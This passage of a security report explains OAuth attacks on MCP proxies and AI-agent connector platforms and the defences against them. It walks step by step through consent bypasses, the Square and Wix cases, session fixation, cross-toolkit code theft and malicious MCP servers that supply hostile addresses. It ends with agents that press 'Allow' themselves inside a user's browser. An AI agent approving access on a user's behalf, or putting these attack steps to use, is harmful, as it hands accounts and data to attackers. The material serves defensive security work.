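The IETF's OAuth working group addressed the problem in a draft update to its security guidance, dated July 2026. Würtele and colleagues describe the attack for brokers in general, including MCP proxies, and attribute it to the study of website sign-in. Their version requires only that an honest client and a malicious one use the same broker, that they share its upstream registration, and that the user doesn't see the broker. It works whether clients register themselves or the broker's staff register them. If the draft becomes a standard unchanged, every broker will have to adopt at least one of two remedies.

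One fix is to register each client separately with each upstream server. The broker gives the client a redirect address that the broker hosts. The client's developer uses that address to register the client with every service it will use, then gives the broker the resulting client ID and secret. When Mallory's client makes a request, the upstream server receives an ID that Ana has never approved, so it prompts her for consent. She gets at most one consent screen, which names the client making the request.

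Registering each client separately with each service takes developers a great deal of work. A broker that connects 50 clients to 100 services needs 100 registrations if the clients share them, and up to 5,000 if they don't. The broker also holds every client's credentials and can act as any of them. Companies built MCP proxies because agents couldn't register upstream, so this remedy is mostly unavailable for MCP.

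The other remedy is for the broker to show the user which client is requesting access and wait for her answer before it contacts the upstream server. The broker may remember that answer for the same client but must never apply it to a different one. The upstream registration can stay shared.

With this remedy, Ana may see two consent screens when she first connects her assistant. The proxy's screen is for approving the assistant, and the upstream server's screen is for approving the proxy. If she later adds a second agent, she will probably see only the proxy's screen, because the upstream server still has her approval of `mcp-proxy` on record. That stored approval is no longer harmful, as long as nobody can bypass the proxy's screen.

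Neither remedy requires changes to the upstream server, so a broker doesn't have to wait for the companies it connects to. An older proposal, Parecki's *OAuth 2.0 Client Intermediary Metadata* (2020), would have given users a clearer consent screen. It suggested that a client should describe any intermediaries when it registers, and that the authorisation server should show them to the user. In Parecki's example, a budgeting application called Budget Bunny reaches the user's data through a partner's application, and a single consent screen names both. But every authorisation server would have had to support the extension, and the client would still have needed a way to register.

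### What counts as one client

Both remedies depend on deciding what counts as one client. Würtele and colleagues define a client here as "a unit of trust", which need not be a single application. Applications may share a registration and a consent decision only if they are under the same administrative control. The broker can treat a website and a phone app from the maker of Ana's assistant as one client, and a company that runs a broker for its own internal applications can treat all of them as one client. Mallory's application is always a separate client, because somebody else controls it.

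The definition spares users redundant consent requests, since Ana gains nothing by approving the same company twice. But the broker has to identify who controls each application, and an MCP proxy with open registration doesn't. DCR typically gives each installation a new ID, so the same assistant on Ana's laptop and desktop looks like two clients. Both are named "Assistant", and Mallory could register a client under that name too. A proxy that treated all clients with the same name as one would bring back the original flaw. It should ask the user to approve each ID separately unless it has better evidence of who controls the client.

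The opposite mistake can happen on platforms where customers build their own agents. If the platform uses one client ID at the proxy for all its customers, the proxy's consent page covers all of them, even though different people control the agents. Under the draft's definition, each customer is a separate client and the platform is a broker, so the platform also has to separate their registrations or ask for consent.

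### What MCP requires

The July 2026 MCP specification requires a proxy with a shared client ID to use a consent screen to get approval for each dynamically registered client before sending the user to the upstream server, even if that server will also ask for consent. Obsidian dates the detailed guidance on these attacks to 25 November 2025, two months after the companies fixed their servers.

The proxy must keep a registry of the client IDs that each user has approved, either in its own database or in cookies that belong only to that server. When a request arrives, the proxy looks up the client ID before it sends anything upstream. If the user has approved this client, the proxy forwards the request. If not, it shows its own consent page and stores the answer before sending the browser upstream. If the proxy asked for consent afterwards, it would already have obtained a calendar token for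 a client that Ana might refuse.

The page has to show the client's name, the permissions it wants at the upstream service, and the registered redirect URI. For Ana's assistant it might look like this:

```
"Assistant" wants to use your calendar

It will be able to:
    read your appointments    (calendar.read)
    read your contacts        (contacts.read)

It will receive access at:
    https://assistant.example/callback

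[ Cancel ]    [ Allow ]
```

Some proxies had shown only a general question, without the client's name or redirect address, and Obsidian warns that people approve such pages blindly. The address matters because Mallory can also call his client "Assistant" and request the same permissions. His consent page would then differ from the legitimate client's only in the redirect address, `https://mallory.example/callback`.

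That protection is weak, because Ana has to read the line and know which address her assistant uses, and Mallory can buy a domain that resembles it. For an agent on her own laptop, the line shows only a loopback address, which is the same for every program. The consent page therefore turns an attack that Ana can't see into consent phishing, which she can refuse but may not recognise. The page is still a clear improvement, because a person who follows a strange link and unexpectedly sees a request for access to her calendar has a reason to stop.

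MCP also requires the page to have the usual protections against cross-site request forgery and framing.

### When the proxy must ask again

MCP ties an approval to the user and the client ID. A careful proxy should also record the redirect URI and the scopes, because those are what the user saw on the page when she agreed. Ana's approval might produce this record:

```
{ "user":         "u-2093",
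  "client_id":    "c-8841",
  "redirect_uri": "https://assistant.example/callback",
  "scopes":       ["calendar.read", "contacts.read"],
  "approved_at":  "2026-12-01T09:14:00Z" }
```

The proxy compares each later request with the record:

| Later request | What the proxy should do |
|---|---|
| The same in every respect | Forward it without asking |
| `c-8841` asks only for `calendar.read` | Forward it and limit the new token to that scope |
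| `c-8841` also asks for `calendar.write` | Ask again and show the added permission |
| `c-9107`, also named "Assistant", asks for the same scopes | Ask, as for any new client |
| `c-8841` gives an address that isn't registered | Refuse and show an error |
| `c-8841` gives a new address after updating its registration | Ask again and show the new address |
| A different user, `u-5510`, connects through `c-8841` | Ask that user |

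The proxy should refuse an unregistered address instead of asking Ana about it, since MCP requires an exact match and she shouldn't have to judge a request that breaks the rules. But if the client's registration has been properly updated to include a new address, the exact match succeeds, and a proxy that checked only the client ID would send Ana's code to an address she has never seen. This could happen if an attacker gained control of the registration, or if the client used a metadata document, which its owner can edit at any time.

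The exception for loopback addresses is also useful when the proxy checks the consent record. If the proxy compares the port number with the one in the record, Ana will face the consent page every time an agent on her laptop starts on a new port. For these addresses, the proxy can ignore the port and compare the rest of the address.

The proxy has to enforce each client's scopes as well as record them. Suppose Ana lets a second agent add appointments. The proxy's calendar token may now allow writing, and the upstream server can't limit that permission to one agent because both agents reach it as `mcp-proxy`. The proxy therefore has to check every tool call against what Ana approved for the client making it. Otherwise her read-only assistant could use the second agent's permission to write to the calendar.

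Ana's calendar account lists only the proxy, so the proxy should give her a list of these approvals and a way to withdraw them. The date in the record would help her find old ones. After she withdraws an approval, the proxy should revoke that client's tokens and treat its next request as new.

A proxy that looks up approvals by user has to check the record before it sends Ana to the upstream server to sign in. Unless the proxy has its own sign-in, it can't yet identify her. Obsidian found that proxies used an anonymous cookie instead, which identifies the browser but not the person using it. Two people who share a browser could then share an approval. A proxy can prevent that by checking the record again after the upstream server has identified the account. The anonymous cookie also doesn't stop Mallory from approving the proxy's page in his own browser and sending Ana a link to the next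 step, as Obsidian's researchers did with the payment company Square's server.

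## Tying the approval to one browser, 2025 to 2026

Square's MCP server let agents query a merchant's data, process transactions and manage payments. It asked users to approve each client on its own consent page before sending the browser to Square's authorisation server. Researchers at Obsidian Security got past this page by giving the approval themselves.

### How the Square attack worked

Against Ana's calendar, the attack would go like this:

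1. Mallory registers a client with the proxy and opens an authorisation request for it in his own browser.
2. The proxy shows him its consent page, and he presses "Allow".
3. The proxy replies with a redirect to the upstream server. Mallory copies the address instead of following it.
4. He sends the address to Ana as a link. It leads to the calendar company's real sign-in server.
5. The upstream server finds Ana's earlier approval of `mcp-proxy`, skips its consent screen and sends her browser to the proxy's callback with a code.
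6. The proxy uses the `state` value in the address to work out which client the code is for. It finds Mallory's client, which has passed the consent page, and sends Ana's browser to his address with a new code.

The copied link would look like this, with some parameters left out:

```
https://login.calendar.example/authorize
  ?client_id=mcp-proxy
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.calendar.example%2Fcallback
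  &state=Rt6wLp0c
```

Ana never visits the proxy's consent page. The proxy has a genuine approval on record, but it can't detect that one person gave it and another signed in.

The researchers used the resulting token to call Square's systems as the victim, which gave them access to transaction history and bank account details. The attack took a single click and worked on anyone who had previously authorised Square's MCP server.

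After an earlier report of the problem, Square restricted which redirect addresses new clients could register. The server didn't apply the restriction to existing clients, so the attack still worked for anyone who had registered a client before the change. Rechecking the stored address at every authorisation request would have fixed this, but the restriction would still only have made the code harder to collect, because the proxy couldn't identify whose browser had given the approval.

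FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers, had the same flaw. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), the flaw's entry in the Dutch national cyber security centre's catalogue, appeared four months after MCP published detailed rules against such attacks. Before version 3.2.0, FastMCP's proxy accepted any valid pair of `state` and code without checking that the browser had just given consent. The reporter confirmed the attack only with GitHub as the upstream server, but the source code showed that it would work with any provider that skips its consent page. The flaw has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, and the score's components record no user interaction and no loss of confidentiality. This is odd, because the attack needs a click and can give the attacker access to the victim's account.

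### A matching value in the address and the browser

Obsidian classes the Square attack as cross-site request forgery, for which the established remedy is for the client to check `state`. The proxy is a client of the upstream server, so it has to make this check too. Square's proxy used the value only to look up where to send the response.

Model Context Protocol's rules set out the repair, which runs in this order when Ana connects her assistant:

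1. Ana presses "Allow" on the proxy's consent page.
2. The proxy generates a random `state` value and stores it.
3. It sends her browser to the upstream server with this value in the address and, in the same response, sets a cookie tied to the value.
4. When her browser returns, the proxy compares the `state` in the address with the cookie. If either is missing or they differ, it rejects the request and issues no code.
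5. The proxy deletes the stored value.

The response in the third step might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://login.calendar.example/authorize
          ?client_id=mcp-proxy&state=Vb3nXq8s
Set-Cookie: consented_state=Vb3nXq8s; Max-Age=600
```

Mallory's copied link now fails because the cookie that matches his `state` is in his own browser. Ana's browser has either no such cookie or one with a different value, set when she connected her own assistant.

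The value has to be random because Mallory might otherwise guess it while Ana is connecting her assistant. He could then repeat the calendar swap by sending her browser to the callback with a code for his own calendar. Deleting the value after one use prevents anyone from reusing a callback address found later in a browser history or server log. The expiry time invalidates values left over when the user abandons an attempt, and MCP's suggested limit is ten minutes.

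### If the proxy sets the cookie too early

MCP forbids the proxy to set this cookie before the user has approved. Suppose a proxy sets it when it displays the consent page, and builds `state` from details that Mallory knows, such as his client's ID and address:

1. Ana opens Mallory's web page and clicks something on it. The page opens a second window with the proxy's authorisation request for his client. The proxy displays its consent page and sets the cookie.
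2. Ana presses nothing in the new window. Mallory's page sends that window on to the upstream server, with a request in the proxy's name and the `state` value that he has worked out.
3. The upstream server finds her approval of `mcp-proxy` and returns her browser to the proxy with a code.
4. The cookie matches `state`, so the proxy sends a code to Mallory's client.

A random `state` would stop Mallory at the second step if it stayed secret, but the cookie would still prove only that the browser had displayed the page. The mistake is worse if the early cookie holds the proxy's list of approved clients, because Mallory then doesn't need to know any value. He opens the same request twice, and the second time the proxy finds his client on the list and skips the consent page.

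### A cookie planted from a subdomain

A server that receives a cookie learns its name and value, but not who set it. A page on `help.calendar.example` can normally set a cookie for the whole of `calendar.example`, and the browser will send it to `mcp.calendar.example` as well. If Mallory has taken over an abandoned help site there, he can get round the new check:

1. He starts a connection at the proxy, approves it in his own browser, and keeps both the upstream link and the cookie.
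2. Ana opens his page on the help site. The page sets his cookie in her browser and sends her to the upstream link.
3. Her browser returns to the proxy with Mallory's `state` and Mallory's cookie, and the two match.

This works because the cookie is anonymous, so the proxy can't tell whether it came from Ana's approval or belongs to someone else. Obsidian lists other ways to plant a cookie, including injecting a script into any subdomain and exploiting flaws that let an attacker add headers to a response.

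Obsidian's example was the MCP server of Wix, a company that hosts websites. The server set this cookie:

```
Set-Cookie: wix_code_verifier=...; Max-Age=600; Path=/;
            HttpOnly; Secure; SameSite=Lax
```

The cookie had all three of the usual protective attributes, but they did not prevent the attack. The researchers simulated an attacker's takeover of `sto.wix.com` by pointing the name at their own machine in a test computer's settings. They therefore showed that Wix's server would accept a planted cookie, but not that an outsider could have planted one at the time. The attack also worked only if the victim's browser did not already have a current cookie from Wix's proxy, which is likely most of the time because the cookie lasted only ten minutes.

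To stop a subdomain from planting the cookie, the proxy can give it a name that begins with `__Host-`:

```
Set-Cookie: __Host-consented_state=Vb3nXq8s; Path=/;
            Secure; HttpOnly; SameSite=Lax; Max-Age=600
```

Browsers accept a cookie with this prefix only if it has the `Secure` attribute and `Path=/`, and has no `Domain` attribute. A page needs `Domain` to set a cookie for other hosts, so the help site can no longer create one that the browser would send to the proxy.

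MCP requires the prefix and the three attributes for cookies that record consent. It also requires the proxy to sign these cookies or keep the data in a server-side session. Each measure has a different job:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `Secure` | Sending the cookie over an unencrypted connection | A subdomain that uses HTTPS can plant a cookie |
| `HttpOnly` | Scripts reading the cookie | Mallory can plant a cookie without reading Ana's |
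| `SameSite=Lax` | Sending the cookie with frames and forms on other sites | Subdomains count as the same site |
| `__Host-` | Planting from a subdomain | A script injected into the proxy's own pages can still set the cookie |
| Signature | Inventing or altering a cookie | Mallory's own cookie has a genuine signature |

The signature matters most when the cookie holds the list of approved clients, because Mallory can't add his client to Ana's list without the proxy's key. But he can approve his client in his own browser and get a correctly signed list that includes it. Without the `__Host-` prefix on the cookie's name, he could plant that list in Ana's browser.

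A proxy usually can't use `SameSite=Strict` for the cookie, because the browser would withhold it when Ana returned from an upstream server on another site, such as GitHub. The proxy would then reject every legitimate attempt.

### A return address inside state

At the unnamed company that Obsidian studied, an attacker needed none of these tricks, because the proxy had no consent page and accepted any return address in `state`. It also gave the same ID to every client that registered, so it couldn't have kept a separate approval for each.

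A proxy that works this way might send a `state` value like the first line here, which decodes to the second:

```
eyJyZWRpcmVjdF91cmkiOiJo...
{"redirect_uri":"https://assistant.example/callback"}
```

The first line is in a standard encoding, not encrypted, so anyone can decode it, put in another address and encode it again. Zhou and colleagues describe an account takeover by the same method at an MCP server they tested.

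The proxy can protect the address by signing it. It computes a short check value from the contents of `state` and a secret key, then recomputes it when the browser returns. If someone has altered the address, the two values differ. Signing needs no database, which is convenient for a service that runs on many machines. But a signature proves only that the proxy produced the signed value, so Mallory could still approve his own client and send Ana the signed link, as in the Square attack. The proxy also can't limit a signed value to one use unless it records the values it has already accepted.

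Alternatively, the proxy can keep the address on its server and put only a random reference in `state`. The link then contains nothing useful to alter, and deleting the record after use makes the reference single-use. All the proxy's machines need access to the same store, and if changes take time to reach every copy of it, a reference might work twice in the meantime. Storage is the better choice where a database is available, because it makes single use easy to enforce. MCP also allows an encrypted cookie, which needs no database. With any of these methods, the proxy still has to check that the returning browser is the one it sent out.

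Protecting `state` would have blocked only one of two attack routes at the unnamed company. An attacker could also have sent the user to the proxy's own authorisation address, where no consent page would have stopped the request.

### Forging the click on "Allow"

All these checks begin when the proxy receives an approval, which arrives as an ordinary web form. Mallory can put a copy of that form on his own page, fill in his client's ID and have Ana's browser submit it as soon as she opens the page. If the proxy accepts the form, it sets the cookie in her browser and sends her upstream. When she returns, the check passes because every step happened in the same browser.

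A CSRF token prevents this. The proxy generates a random value each time it displays the consent page, puts it in a hidden form field and keeps a copy in a cookie or on the server. It accepts an approval only if the two match. Mallory's page can make Ana's browser submit a form, but it can't read the token from the real consent page. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, a guide for developers, kept the copy in a `__Host-` cookie and cleared it after use. Without the prefix, Mallory could plant a cookie containing a token of his choice and put the same token in his form.

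The server can also check where the form came from. Browsers send an `Origin` header, which names the site that submitted the form, and a `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, which describes how that site is related to the server's own. A script on Mallory's page can't change either header. The laboratory software company eLabNext relies on these headers without a token. According to its *Submit an OAuth2 consent decision*, eLabNext's server requires `Sec-Fetch-Site` to be `same-origin`, and otherwise checks the `Origin` or `Referer` header against a list of permitted sites. Accepting `same-site` as well would be a mistake, because it would admit a form from the abandoned help site.

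Checking the `Origin` or `Referer` header takes less code than using a token, but a server needs a safe rule for requests that have neither header. Some software uses both methods. go-oidc-provider's *Use case — Custom consent UI* describes a sign-in library that generates and checks the token, checks the headers, and leaves only the page's design to the developer.

`SameSite=Lax` only partly protects against forged approvals. The browser doesn't send `Lax` cookies with a form submitted from another site, which protects a server that recognises the user by a session cookie and refuses the form without it. But an MCP proxy often doesn't know the user yet, so it may accept a forged form that arrives with no cookies and then set new ones in its reply. `Lax` also doesn't stop a form on a subdomain. It gives no protection if the server accepts an approval through an ordinary link, because the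 browser sends `Lax` cookies when a user follows a link.

Remembered approvals need similar care because the proxy skips the consent form. Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (2026) reports that FastMCP versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could silently reuse an approval when another site sent the browser to the proxy, if the operator had enabled remembered approvals. Version 3.2.0 had fixed the flaw from March. Version 3.3.0 checks the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header and shows the consent page if the header is missing or the request appears to come from another site. Agents that run on their own websites normally send users to the proxy from another site, so those users will probably see the consent page every time.

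### Cloudflare's consent functions

With so many separate checks, a developer can easily leave one out. In June 2026, Cloudflare's guide offered sample code for each check. The callback sample looked up the stored `state` but had only a comment where it should have compared the value with the cookie. A developer who pasted the code without adding the comparison would have recreated Square's flaw.

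The October 2026 version of Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* leaves these checks to the company's OAuth library. If Ana connects an agent to a server that uses GitHub as its upstream provider, the functions run in this order:

1. Her browser arrives with the agent's request. `describeConsent` supplies what the page must show: the client's name, the scopes and the host that will receive access. `beginConsent` stores the request on the server and returns a random-looking reference, called a handle, that works once. It also supplies headers that set a `__Host-` cookie and forbid framing.
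2. Ana presses "Allow", and the form sends the handle with her decision. `approveConsent` checks the handle against the cookie and returns the stored request. If she had refused, `denyConsent` would have sent her back to the agent with an error.
3. `beginUpstream` stores the approved request, along with the PKCE verifier for the exchange with GitHub. It returns a `state` value and ties it to her browser with a `__Host-` cookie.
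4. GitHub sends her browser back. `finishUpstream` checks `state` against the cookie and returns the original request and the verifier. The server exchanges GitHub's code for a token, and `completeAuthorization` prepares the redirect to the agent.

The handle serves as a CSRF token and also protects the details of the request. The form contains no client ID or redirect URI, so a forged form can't substitute Mallory's. If Mallory approves the page himself and sends Ana the GitHub link, `finishUpstream` rejects her browser in the last step. The optional `isConsentRemembered` function lets the server skip the page, but only if the client, redirect URI and scopes all match an earlier approval.

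Developers still write the page's HTML, and a mistake there can undo the protection. The client chooses its own name, so Mallory could register a client whose name contains a script. If the page inserted the name without escaping it, the script would run on the genuine consent page, where it could read the handle and press "Allow". Cloudflare tells developers to use a template system that escapes such text. The earlier version of the guide also included a Content Security Policy that blocks unapproved scripts, which would help if the escaping failed.

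### Cross-user session fixation

The Square attack is closely related to one that Würtele and colleagues describe in the IETF's draft security update of July 2026. They call it cross-user OAuth session fixation. In session fixation, an attacker gets a victim to continue a session that the attacker has set up. Mallory doesn't need a client of his own for this version, only an account with the assistant that Ana might use:

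1. He signs in to the assistant and presses "Connect calendar". The assistant creates a link to the authorisation server, with a `state` value that identifies his session.
2. He sends the link to Ana.
3. She approves the assistant, or the server finds an earlier approval and doesn't ask.
4. Her browser returns to the assistant with a code. The assistant reads `state`, finds Mallory's session and attaches Ana's calendar to his account.

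This is the reverse of the calendar swap, in which Ana's account ended up with Mallory's calendar. As in the OAuth 1.0 flaw of 2009, the attacker starts the connection and the victim approves it.

Developers build clients this way because a phone app often leaves OAuth to a server run by its maker. The app gets a link from that server and opens it in the phone's browser, where the user isn't signed in to the assistant. The server won't receive a cookie that identifies the user, so it puts a session identifier in the link.

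PKCE doesn't prevent this attack or the one on Square. It stops the calendar swap because Mallory's code comes from one attempt and the assistant's verifier from another. Here there is only one attempt. Ana's link carries the challenge that the assistant created for Mallory's session. The authorisation server ties Ana's code to that challenge, and the assistant uses `state` to find the matching verifier. The check passes because the assistant both started the request and redeemed the code, and PKCE doesn't check whose browser was used to approve the request.

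If a client kept the verifier in a browser cookie, the exchange would fail in Ana's browser. But the protection would come from the cookie, and Mallory could defeat it by planting his own cookie in her browser. RFC 9700 allows some clients to rely on PKCE instead of checking `state`, but that isn't safe for a client that keeps its verifiers on a server and looks them up by `state`.

In one variant, even a well-protected cookie doesn't help. Some clients first give the user a link to their own site, such as this one:

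```
https://assistant.example/connect?session=m-5521
```

When someone opens the link, the assistant sets a cookie for session `m-5521` and redirects the browser to the authorisation server. If Mallory sends Ana this link, the assistant itself puts his session in her browser. The `__Host-` prefix doesn't prevent this, because the cookie comes from the right host. When she returns from the authorisation server, the cookie and `state` match.

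The draft would therefore require the client to ensure that the same user starts and finishes the connection. The simplest way is to check, before exchanging the code, that the new connection belongs to the session in which the user is already signed in. MCP's rules require only the same browser, which is reasonable for a proxy that has no accounts of its own and can't yet identify the user. A client with user accounts can also check that the user is the same.

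If the callback can't read the user's session, the draft lets the company move the callback to the site where users sign in, ask the user to sign in again, or redirect the browser to the place where the session exists. For a phone app, this means a redirect into the app itself. If Ana had opened Mallory's link on her phone, the browser would have passed the result to her copy of the assistant, which could have refused it because it hadn't started the connection. The client must fix the destination of this redirect in advance, because an attacker who could change it would have an open redirector.

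## Agents connected to many services, 2025 to 2026

In most of the attacks described so far, Mallory ran his own client or misused someone else's. When an assistant connects to many services, he can also attack by running one of those services.

OAuth usually involves a few well-known authorisation servers and many clients from unknown developers. Luo, Wang and colleagues point out in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (USENIX Security 2025) that platforms for connecting services reverse this arrangement. A company such as Google or Microsoft runs the client, and outside developers contribute services with their own authorisation servers. The client has to send users to those servers and exchange codes with them, even though some of the servers may be hostile.

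### A code sent to the wrong service

Würtele and colleagues call the resulting attack cross-toolkit OAuth account takeover. A toolkit is a set of tools that the client reaches through one OAuth configuration. Suppose that Ana's assistant runs on its maker's server and that she has already connected her calendar. Mallory publishes a travel planner for the same assistant:

1. Ana starts connecting the travel planner. The assistant records her choice in her browser session and sends her to Mallory's authorisation server with a fresh `state` value.
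2. Mallory's server immediately redirects her browser to the calendar company's real authorisation server. The redirect contains an ordinary calendar request from the assistant, except that Mallory has inserted the `state` value he just received.
3. The calendar server finds Ana's earlier approval, skips the consent screen and sends her browser back to the assistant with a code.
4. The assistant checks `state`, which matches. According to her session she is connecting the travel planner, so the assistant sends the code to Mallory's server to exchange it for a token.
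5. Mallory starts connecting a calendar to his own account at the assistant and substitutes Ana's code for his. The assistant redeems it with its own secret and attaches her calendar to his account.

Ana's browser makes these two requests, shown decoded and with some parameters left out:

```
https://travel.mallory.example/authorize
  ?client_id=assistant-902
  &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback/travel
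  &state=p4Xw9sKd

https://login.calendar.example/authorize
  ?client_id=assistant-417
  &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback/calendar
  &state=p4Xw9sKd
```

Exact matching doesn't stop this, because the second request contains the address that the assistant registered with the calendar company. The code goes to that address, and the assistant then discloses it. PKCE doesn't help either, because Mallory can put the challenge from his own calendar connection in the request he writes, as in the attack through an open redirector.

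A consent screen would be weak protection, since it would name an assistant that Ana does use. Mallory may also be able to suppress the screen, because some servers let a parameter in the request decide whether it appears, and in this attack he writes the request. Luo and colleagues confirmed that this worked at GitHub, Dropbox and Xiaomi.

### Comparing the return address with the session

The draft by Würtele and colleagues requires the client to give each connection its own redirect URI and to store the connection's identifier in the user's session. When the browser returns, the client checks that the URI matches the stored identifier. Here Ana comes back to `/callback/calendar` while her session contains `travel`, so the assistant stops before sending the code.

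Mallory could try to get round this by putting `/callback/travel` in the request to the calendar company, but the calendar server refuses that address because the assistant never registered it there. The defence therefore needs exact matching at the server as well as the comparison at the client.

Separate addresses achieve nothing if the client doesn't compare them with the session:

| How the assistant decides which service issued a code | What Mallory can do |
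|---|---|
| By the session alone | Receive Ana's calendar code, as above |
| By the return address alone | Send her browser to `/callback/calendar` with a code for his own calendar, which the assistant attaches to her account |
| By both, which must agree | Neither |

The identifier has to be unique across everything the client connects to. If several companies use the same client, the identifier must also distinguish between them. Otherwise, Mallory could set up a toolkit with the same identifier as the calendar's.

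OAuth already had a defence against confusion between authorisation servers, in which each server identifies itself by a web address called its issuer. The draft accepts this as a substitute only if the client has dropped the implicit grant and looks up the server's other addresses from the issuer each time. Many platforms let developers enter those addresses by hand, so Mallory could combine the calendar company's approval page with his own token address. Luo and colleagues add that two legitimate toolkits can share an issuer, such as Dropbox's official one and a customer's version with different permissions.

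### What the platform studies found

For their 2025 paper, Luo and colleagues identified 24 platforms and excluded six that didn't accept services from outside developers. The remaining 18 included workflow tools, voice assistants, smart-home systems and AI assistants. Their testing tool started connecting one service, changed the redirect address to another service's, and recorded whether the connection still succeeded. They could therefore test a platform without building a malicious service for it, though they also carried out the attacks by hand with their own accounts.

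Sixteen of the 18 platforms were vulnerable. Eleven could send an authorization code to the wrong service, and the other five could accept an attacker's code as coming from a legitimate service. At nine of the 16, the victim only had to click a link, and the attacker didn't have to publish the malicious service. The two exceptions, Zapier and IFTTT, already compared the return address with the stored connection.

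The worst case was Microsoft Power Automate, which connects applications so that one can trigger actions in another. One click could expose a victim's Outlook email or the secrets in an Azure account. Even people who had never used Power Automate were vulnerable, because it was pre-approved on Microsoft's server and needed no consent from them. The flaw was rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity. An unnamed AI assistant platform had no `state` check. Its engineers added one after the first report, but the platform still accepted an attacker's code until the researchers contacted them again.

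By November 2024, more than 120 days after the reports, 11 of the 16 vendors had replied and nine had fixed their platforms. Six of the nine had adopted the full comparison. The other three had added a consent screen, which relies on the user to reject the malicious service. A platform that uses a single return address for every service can't switch immediately, because each service has to register the new address first. Microsoft showed an extra consent screen while developers made the change.

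An agent's developer can leave OAuth to a company whose "token vault" connects to the services and stores the tokens. A second study, *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found eight of these providers open to attacks by one customer on another. Mallory can attack without an open marketplace by becoming a customer of the vault and adding a hostile service. That service can then steal codes meant for another customer's agent, even if that customer accepts no outside tools.

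Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents, had this flaw because all its customers shared one return address. Amazon gave each connection a unique return address and now enforces the match between them. The study also found 40 vendors vulnerable to session fixation, in which the victim completes a connection that the attacker started. The researchers confirmed that 27 Android apps connect to outside services. Of these, 23 were vulnerable, and the researchers' scanner detected 20 of them with no false positives.

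The extra redirect to the agent's own site, which protects against session fixation, can leak codes. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, described two Microsoft services that let an attacker choose where this redirect went. In Power Automate, it could lead to a community page where an attacker had planted a script that read the code. The remedy is again to require an exact match for the destination, or to use a destination that the browser can't change.

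Agents inside messaging apps such as Slack or Telegram have no web page that the vault can send the user to. Microsoft's Copilot Studio instead has the user copy a PIN into the chat, which shows that the person in the chat also completed the sign-in. The PIN doesn't help if the chatbot is malicious, as in CoPhish, where Ana typed the number for Mallory.

Vendors continued to respond in 2026. Barbettini (2026), in *How Arcade Proactively Addressed The First Major Identity Vulnerability in Agentic AI*, described new variants of the takeover as a form of identity phishing. According to Luo and colleagues, Arcade, which provides tools for agents, had also changed a proposal for MCP after the researchers' report.

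### Addresses that a hostile MCP server supplies

An MCP client asks the MCP server where to send the user for approval. If the server belongs to Mallory, so does the answer.

Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* describes a flaw in `use-mcp`, a library for web applications that connect to MCP servers. The library opened whatever approval address the server supplied. If an address begins with `javascript:`, the browser runs the rest of it as code on the current page. Mallory's server could supply such an address to run code inside the application where Ana was signed in and take over her account there, without Ana approving anything.

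The client can prevent this by parsing the address and accepting only `https:`, with an exception for `http:` on the user's own machine where developers need it. A list of forbidden schemes is riskier because the developer might leave one out.

An address can use a safe scheme and still lead to an unsafe destination. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springaicommunity/Mcp-Client-Security package* (2026) describes a flaw in a security package for Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications. When dynamic registration was on, the package fetched OAuth addresses supplied by MCP servers without checking whether they led into the application's private network. Mallory could use such a client to send requests to machines he couldn't reach himself. The client should refuse private addresses and check again if an address redirects to another.

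### A real sign-in page and a stolen code

In September 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official Python software development kit (SDK) fixed a flaw that could expose a user's authorization code even after she signed in on the right page. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) credits the discovery to the security company Cycode, which demonstrated the theft from start to finish.

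The flaw lay in how the client handled an authorisation server's description, the document that lists its addresses. Mallory could serve one like this:

```
{ "issuer":                 "https://login.calendar.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.calendar.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint":         "https://mallory.example/token" }
```

The client sends Ana to the calendar company's real server, where she signs in and approves. Her browser returns with a genuine code. The client then sends the code, its PKCE verifier and any client secret to the token address, which belongs to Mallory. He redeems the code at the real server. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the client has sent him the verifier, which he would otherwise lack.

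Several checks go by the name of issuer validation, and each stops a different version of the attack:

| What Mallory does | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| Serves a description from his own site that names the real service as issuer | The client compares the issuer in the description with the address it used to look the description up |
| Names himself as issuer but gives the real service's approval page | The client compares the `iss` value in the response with the issuer it expected |
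| Sends a client that already holds a secret for the real service to his own server | The client ties each stored secret to one issuer and never sends it to another |

The second row matters because the first check alone would miss this attack. Mallory's description would be consistent, with his own address as issuer. But when Ana returned from the calendar company, the response would list that company as the issuer, and the client would stop before sending the code. This works only if the real server includes `iss` in its response, and many servers don't.

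Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, published months before the fix, describes what appears to be the same weakness. Belt had reported it to Anthropic, which accepted the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate of a problem already under public discussion. Belt proposed making `iss` mandatory and requiring all of a server's addresses to share the issuer's origin. The origin rule would also work with servers that don't send `iss`, but it would reject some legitimate servers, such as Google's, which use different hosts for the approval page and the token exchange.

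The fixed versions of the SDK, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, work out which authorisation server to expect before fetching its description, and reject a description that names a different one. Upgrading isn't enough for two of the SDK's sign-in components, which programs use when no person is present. Developers who use them also have to name the server the credentials belong to in the `issuer=` setting. In version 1.30.0, Python hides the warning about this by default.

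The Hacker News reports severity scores of 7.5 out of 10 for those two components and 6.5 for the one that asks a person to sign in. The higher score makes sense because nobody has to approve anything and the client secret keeps working until someone changes it. After upgrading, developers should clear stored client registrations, since old ones aren't tied to a particular server. If a client may have connected to a hostile server, they should also replace the client's secret and revoke its tokens.

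### When an agent operates the browser

Some agents work inside Ana's browser, where she is already signed in to her accounts. Such an agent can press "Allow" itself, and the authorisation server can't reliably distinguish its click from hers, because the click comes from the genuine consent page with her cookies, the right CSRF token and the right `Sec-Fetch-Site` header. If the button works only after the pointer moves, the agent can move the pointer. These defences show that an approval came from the right page in the right browser, which used to be good evidence that a person had given it.

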